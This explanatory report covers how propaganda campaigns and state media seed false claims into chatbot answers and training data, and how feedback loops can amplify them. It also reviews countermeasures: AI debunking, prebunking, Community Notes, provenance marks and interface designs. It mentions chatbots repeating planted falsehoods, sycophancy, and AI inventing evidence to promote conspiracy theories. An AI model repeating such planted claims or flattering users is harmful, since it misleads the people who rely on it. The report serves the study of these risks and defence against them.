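| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Pravda claims, both obscure and well known | 5% | 8% (Pravda only) |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | – | 18% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% | – |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda narratives about Ukraine | Under 10% | Rare |
| GDI | Claims with little or no reliable coverage | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) | – |
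| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | – | 4% to 35%, depending on language |

Much of the disagreement is about which questions to test chatbots on. Suppose one question in a thousand falls into a data void, and a chatbot presents a false claim as true in 20% to 34% of those cases. Out of a million questions, it would give 200 to 340 such answers. An auditor who asked only about data voids would report a rate a thousand times higher than the average user would see. Both rates would be correct, but neither would measure how many people believed the false answers.

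#### Text that enters through training

The tests above mostly concern what chatbots find when they search, but state media can also influence a model through its training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues found this in six studies, reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They identified state-coordinated text in open training data, ran training experiments and audited commercial models. A government that controls its country's media can therefore influence AI without trying to, because developers collect whatever is online.

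The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models were substantially better at completing phrases from state media. This shows that they have memorised more of that text, but a model can complete a slogan without supporting it in its other answers.

### Links that dampen

Some interactions weaken the pathways. The most familiar is competition for attention, which has been partly tested. If a person reads 20 posts a day, chosen at random from 1,000, and a campaign wrote 50 of the 1,000, the person will read one of the campaign's posts a day on average. If AI doubles everyone's output, the campaign will have 100 posts out of 2,000, and a person who still reads 20 will still see one of them on average. Many covert operations have failed to find an audience, which fits this pattern, but crowding also makes accurate posts harder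 to find.

Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out, but this is conjecture because the election experiment described earlier did not test it.

Distrust can lead people to check claims more often, which would weaken the effects of persuasion, sycophancy and planted text. This link has been only partly tested, because in Jones and colleagues' study, the people who stopped trusting an always-wrong assistant had been given the right answers and did not have to look for them.

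Developers can also respond to distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* removed the Pravda sites from its training data because its developers knew about the network. A campaign that attracts attention may therefore lose some of its influence.

### When distrust becomes a harm

Distrust helps only if people reject false claims more often than true ones. Suppose four people each see 100 reports, of which 90 are true:

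| Person | True reports believed | False reports believed |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 90 | 10 |
| Rejects half at random | 45 | 5 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 81 | 2 |

Someone who rejects every claim believes no falsehoods but also learns nothing. A study that counted only false beliefs would still give this person the best score.

Ferrara describes two ways of failing, credulity and cynicism. As convincing fakes spread, people may sensibly start to discount all digital evidence. This keeps each of them from being fooled, but it also makes it hard for someone with a genuine video of a crime to get anyone to believe it. People and institutions also have to spend more time and money establishing what happened, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax". *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that arguments could lose their value in a similar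 way.

Warnings about disinformation can add to the damage it does. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites research suggesting that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people doubt credible reports and increase support for repressive policies. It also describes Operation Overload, a campaign that flooded analysts with requests to debunk claims. The campaign could waste analysts' time even if nobody believed the claims.

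### How strong is a feedback loop?

In a feedback loop, an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, a chatbot finds a false claim online and repeats it, some users post the answer, and chatbots then find more copies of the claim. The invented disease bixonimania completed most of this loop when AI systems repeated it and human researchers repeated it after them.

Suppose 100 extra copies of a claim lead to 70 extra chatbot answers that repeat it, and those 70 answers lead people to post 49 new copies. Each link has a strength of 0.7, so the share that returns after one trip around the loop is

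g = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The 49 new copies lead to about 24 more, then 12, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives about 196 copies, nearly double the original 100. For any g between 0 and 1,

total effect = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

Halving the strength of one link reduces g to 0.245 and the total effect to about 1.3 times the original disturbance. Longer loops tend to be weaker, because every link below 1 reduces what returns:

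| Links in the loop | g | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two links of 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| One link of 0.7 and one of 0.35 | 0.245 | 1.32 |
| Four links of 0.7 | 0.24 | 1.32 |
| Four links of 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| Four links of 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.91 |

If g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before. The claim then keeps spreading until something else limits it, such as a shortage of people willing to post it.

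Dampening links can make g negative. If 100 extra copies alert fact-checkers, who get 30 copies removed, that loop has a g of −0.3. When it operates alongside the first loop, the combined g is 0.49 − 0.3 = 0.19, and the total effect falls from 1.96 to 1.23.

Nobody seems to have estimated g for a whole loop of this kind. The audits of planted text measure how often chatbots repeat a claim, but not how many users post it again or how many later answers those posts affect. Researchers could plant a harmless invented fact, such as the nickname of a fictional bridge, and track its copies over several months. They would need to estimate g precisely, because an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total effect from 5 to 10.

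### Do the harms compound?

Yang and colleagues argue that persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops probably amplify one another, creating "compounding systemic risk". For instance, people who have stopped practising a skill may be easier to persuade, and what they then write may influence later models. Yang and colleagues consider the problem urgent because a society may have to act before it loses the capacity to respond.

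In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales develops a broader version of this argument. He considers a future in which AI causes several harms at once, such as cyberattacks, unemployment and disinformation. The combined damage could be much worse than the sum of the separate harms if some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the others.

Bales gives four ways this could happen. Inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, just as COVID-19 at its peak left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in preventing it. And disinformation could stop a society from agreeing on what its problems are.

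These effects could also form a loop. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation makes society work less well, which increases unemployment. People who lose their jobs become alienated and more open to disinformation. Bales considers such loops most worrying when the effect fades slowly from one round to the next (g is close to 1 in the formula).

This is a good reason to study interactions, but it does not show that they are strong. Bales aims only to show that such a crisis is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. He acknowledges that harms can also reduce one another. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

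A feedback loop made of plausible links can still be improbable as a whole. If each of four links had an 80% chance of being real, independently of the others, the chance that all four were real would be 41%. Even if all four were real, a loop in which each link passed on half of the change it received would add only 7% to the original disturbance.

Two other accounts of compounding also explain how the links could work without measuring a complete loop. Ferrara describes the effects of generative AI as mutually reinforcing, and Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* presents a conceptual model in which an oversupply of claims interacts with other mechanisms. Liu and colleagues provide experimental evidence for one link, the effect of AI help on people's later performance, but they note that there is little evidence on how such small harms would build up over time.

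Feedback can amplify improvements too. *AI for epistemics* argues that AI could make people's understanding of the world much better as well as much worse. If an AI tool made it easier to check claims, people might publish more accurate information, which would improve later AI answers. With a g of 0.49, that loop would nearly double the original benefit.

A runaway loop should eventually show up, for example as a steady rise in the share of chatbot answers that contain false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that this share fell from 35% in its August 2025 audit to just over 28% in its January 2026 audit. The two audits used different claims, so the fall does not prove that chatbots improved, but it gives no sign of a runaway loop over those five months.

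## Which interventions weaken a pathway?

An intervention can help without blocking a pathway completely. In the feedback loop described above, halving the strength of one of the two links reduced the total effect by about a third. Telling models to argue accurately, changing how feeds rank posts and limiting submissions all weaken a link. Other interventions correct false beliefs, slow the spread of false posts, show where content came from or encourage people to check AI answers.

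### Correcting beliefs

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the AI responded to that evidence.

In its 2026 experiments, the team replicated the effect and found that it depends on facts and arguments. Costello and colleagues measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and participants started at about 80.

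| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) | Believers who moved below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Conversation with facts | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| First | Conversation without facts | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| Second | Conversation with facts | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Second | One message with facts | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Second | Conversation on another subject | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Most participants still leaned toward their theory afterwards, but with less confidence. The conversation also reduced belief among people one might expect to resist it. It lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group among those whose friends and family largely shared the belief, and by 10.7 points among those with low trust in AI.

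The result for a single message matters in practice because a health agency could post one tailored reply far more easily than it could persuade someone to hold a conversation. But a debunking chatbot needs an audience as much as a campaign chatbot does, and people who believe a conspiracy theory may not seek out a chatbot that debunks it. Whoever controls the chatbot could also use the same method to promote conspiracy theories, since AI can promote them about as effectively as it can debunk them if it is free to invent evidence.

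#### Warning people in advance

Prebunking is meant to protect people from a false claim by showing them a weakened version of it, along with the facts, before they encounter the real one. Experts used to write a separate warning for each rumour, which was too slow during an election.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested whether AI could write the warnings. Before the 2024 US election, 4,293 registered voters read either an AI-written prebunk or a text about remote work, and then an article promoting one of five election myths, such as the claim that hackers change results. The articles were adapted from real ones on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, according to Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*.

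Average belief in the myth, on a 0-to-10 scale, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 without the prebunk and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 with it. The prebunk therefore made a difference of about 0.5 points, mostly by preventing the article from persuading people. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. A smaller effect remained a week later.

The prebunk also reduced the damage to people's confidence that officials would count votes accurately nationwide, by about 0.19 points. A week later, this effect was no longer statistically significant.

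Prebunking articles that a human had reviewed worked no better than those straight from the AI. But people had already done much of the work by repeatedly refining the instructions and supplying official information about election security. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* explains that a prebunk must also repeat the false claim clearly enough for readers to understand it, without making it persuasive.

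Participants read the prebunk immediately before the false article, which is probably when it works best. A voter might see a prebunk in September and the rumour in November, or see only the rumour.

### Slowing the spread

Community Notes, a system on X, lets volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to write notes too, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of labour.

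AI has greatly increased the supply of Community Notes on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. The researchers work for the company that runs X, and their own AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes in June 2026.

#### Are AI notes better than human ones?

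Two studies seem to disagree about whether X displays a larger share of AI-written or human-written Community Notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined seven months of data and found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and found that X displayed 13.1% of its notes and 18.0% of human ones.

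The difference arises partly because R Street compared notes on different posts, while Li and Bakker compared notes on the same ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 versus 0.18). Politically moderate raters were about 10 percentage points more favourable to AI notes than to human ones, and the gap was smaller among those with stronger political leanings.

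Submission has since become faster. By June 2026, the company's AI writer was submitting the first note on 60% of the posts that it and another writer had both noted. Ratings still take time. In R Street's data, notes that got a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

These studies measured whether raters found notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. A common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary, such as when they correct a joke.

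#### How much do notes reduce sharing?

One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. The effect on all sharing of false posts is smaller, because many posts never get a note and others spread before it arrives:

total reduction = share of false posts with notes × share of reposts still to come × 0.46

The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no note displayed on 93.1% of the false midterm claims it examined. The table starts from the remaining share, about 7%, and assumes that posts with notes would have spread as widely as the other posts if they had not been given notes.

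| False posts with notes | Reposts still to come | Total reduction in reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 7% | 80% | 2.6% |
| 13% (86% more notes) | 50% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 11.5% |

The 7% figure comes from partisan election claims, an especially hard case, so notes probably do more on other subjects. Even so, getting more notes displayed would help much more than writing them faster.

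The main obstacle is a shortage of ratings. *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026) reports that 88% of all notes still need more ratings. X has also tried having an AI draft notes that people then help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the feedback improved these notes, but that X displayed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, again because too few people took part.

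More ratings would not solve the problem of partisan disagreement. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that the count was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that both people and AI systems wrote notes about the claim, but none won enough agreement to appear. Requiring agreement across political lines makes it harder for one side to misuse the system, but it also blocks accurate corrections of the most divisive claims.

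#### Who writes the corrections?

AI has also concentrated the writing of notes among fewer authors. In September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote 55% of displayed notes, although X created the system partly to let users decide what needed correcting. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and DiResta acknowledges that X's notes may be good. But about 9% of them are rated helpful, roughly the same as for other leading AI writers, so they seem to dominate mainly because X writes so many. If X's models tend to miss certain kinds of errors, the notes will probably miss them too.

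### Showing where content came from

A provenance mark shows where a file came from, rather than responding to a particular claim as a correction does. One common approach is signed metadata, information stored with a photo or video that others can check for tampering. Many cameras, editing programs and AI tools use an open standard for signed metadata called C2PA.

When someone takes a photo, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the image changes. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device, then signs this record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then recompute the hash to see whether the image has changed. If an editor crops the photo, compatible software can add a new signed entry describing the change.

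A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but the scene may still not be real, because someone could photograph a fake image on a screen. The metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, some apps remove it when they compress an image, and anyone can delete it. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that an image is fake.

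A watermark is harder to remove by accident because it is part of the content. It can be a faint pattern in an image's pixels or, in text, a slight preference for certain words, which software can detect but a reader will not notice. Heavy editing can still destroy it, and someone running an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

#### The European law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it. It also requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the EU market until 2 December to start marking their output, and that extension has now ended (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Anthropic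 had set out its plans for marking Claude's text by late August, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

Ball objects that a company can fully comply with the marking rule while ordinary people learn nothing. Someone who receives a marked image in a group chat cannot see the mark and may have no access to a detector. The mark helps them only if the chat app reads it and shows a label.

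#### What labels do to true content

Visible labels have a different problem, because readers can take a label about how content was made as a mild warning that it may be false. In a 2024 study, Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the US and the UK. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, even when it was true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

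Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. Suppose 20 of 100 images come from AI, and four of those are meant to deceive. Labels appear on 14 of the 16 harmless AI images but on none of the deceptive ones, whose makers removed the labels. Someone who takes a missing label as a sign of authenticity will trust the 86 unlabeled images more, even though 4.7% of them are deceptive, compared with 4% of all images.

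Signatures on genuine recordings could reduce the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a signed video as fake. But if people come to expect a signature, they may doubt a witness whose old phone cannot add one.

### Getting people to check

Designers can also change how a chatbot presents its answers. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about nutrition with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

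Another option is to have the AI express uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were right more often. This should work in a real product only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges on everything, people will probably learn to ignore the hedges.

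An AI can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict. Danry and colleagues (2023) tested this with 204 people who judged whether a reason supported a claim. Those whose AI framed its explanation as a question were better at spotting bad reasoning than those whose AI explained the flaw.

People may not keep using such designs. Participants in the 2021 experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that prevented the most overreliance. People also found an accuracy-first chatbot less satisfying than a more agreeable one. The experiments were too short to show what happens when someone can turn the prompts off. A developer could test this by switching the prompts on for a random group of users and counting how many still have them on after three months.

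Asking for the user's answer first could also increase sycophancy, because it gives the chatbot an opinion to agree with. The interface could prevent this by hiding the user's answer from the chatbot until it has written its own.

### Why a helpful warning can still do harm

A general warning about misinformation can make people doubt accurate news as well as false news. Suppose someone sees 90 true reports and 10 false ones, and a warning changes how many they believe:

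| | True reports believed | False reports believed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% of 90 = 72 | 50% of 10 = 5 |
| After the warning | 75% of 90 = 67.5 | 30% of 10 = 3 |

The warning reduces belief in false reports by 20 percentage points and in true ones by only 5. But true reports are so much more common that the person loses 4.5 true beliefs to avoid 2 false ones. This could still be worthwhile if the false reports are dangerous, such as advice to stop taking insulin.

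Correcting a particular claim is less likely to have this effect. In Linegar and colleagues' prebunking experiment, the intervention reduced belief in the myth and increased belief in true facts about elections.

An intervention can also depend on something that another pathway is weakening. AI-written notes frequently cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking organisations. If AI summaries deprive such publishers of readers and income, AI note writers will have fewer reliable reports to cite. The AI note writer that DiResta built for the midterms also relied on such reporting. Many official election websites block bots, so it often had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

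### Could AI improve collective reasoning overall?

The case for optimism is that AI makes many parts of good reasoning easier. It can find evidence against a belief, explain a technical document or translate for people who don't share a language. Several of these uses already work in experiments.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could extend such benefits to political discussion. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study and discuss an issue, typically have 50 to 200 members because they need trained staff and meeting places. AI could summarise thousands of contributions, encourage people to reflect before posting and help moderators keep discussions civil. Each extra participant would cost little. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland want people to keep making the decisions, and warn that AI summaries can leave out minority views.

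Yang and colleagues warn that such improvements will not happen by default. One reason is commercial. Enríquez and colleagues point out that users may prefer being validated to being challenged.

Another reason is that developers can improve AI fastest where they can check its answers quickly. A computer can test a program in seconds, and a user can approve an answer almost as fast. It may take years to learn whether advice about a pension reform was sound, and even then people may disagree. Without deliberate effort, AI could therefore get better at pleasing people faster than it gets better at helping them judge difficult questions.

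The cost of corrections also falls on people who gain little from them. DiResta found that an independent developer who wants a notes bot to search X has to pay for access. Meanwhile, some people who post false claims earn money from the attention. Cheaper AI reduces the cost of corrections, but someone still has to be willing to pay the rest.
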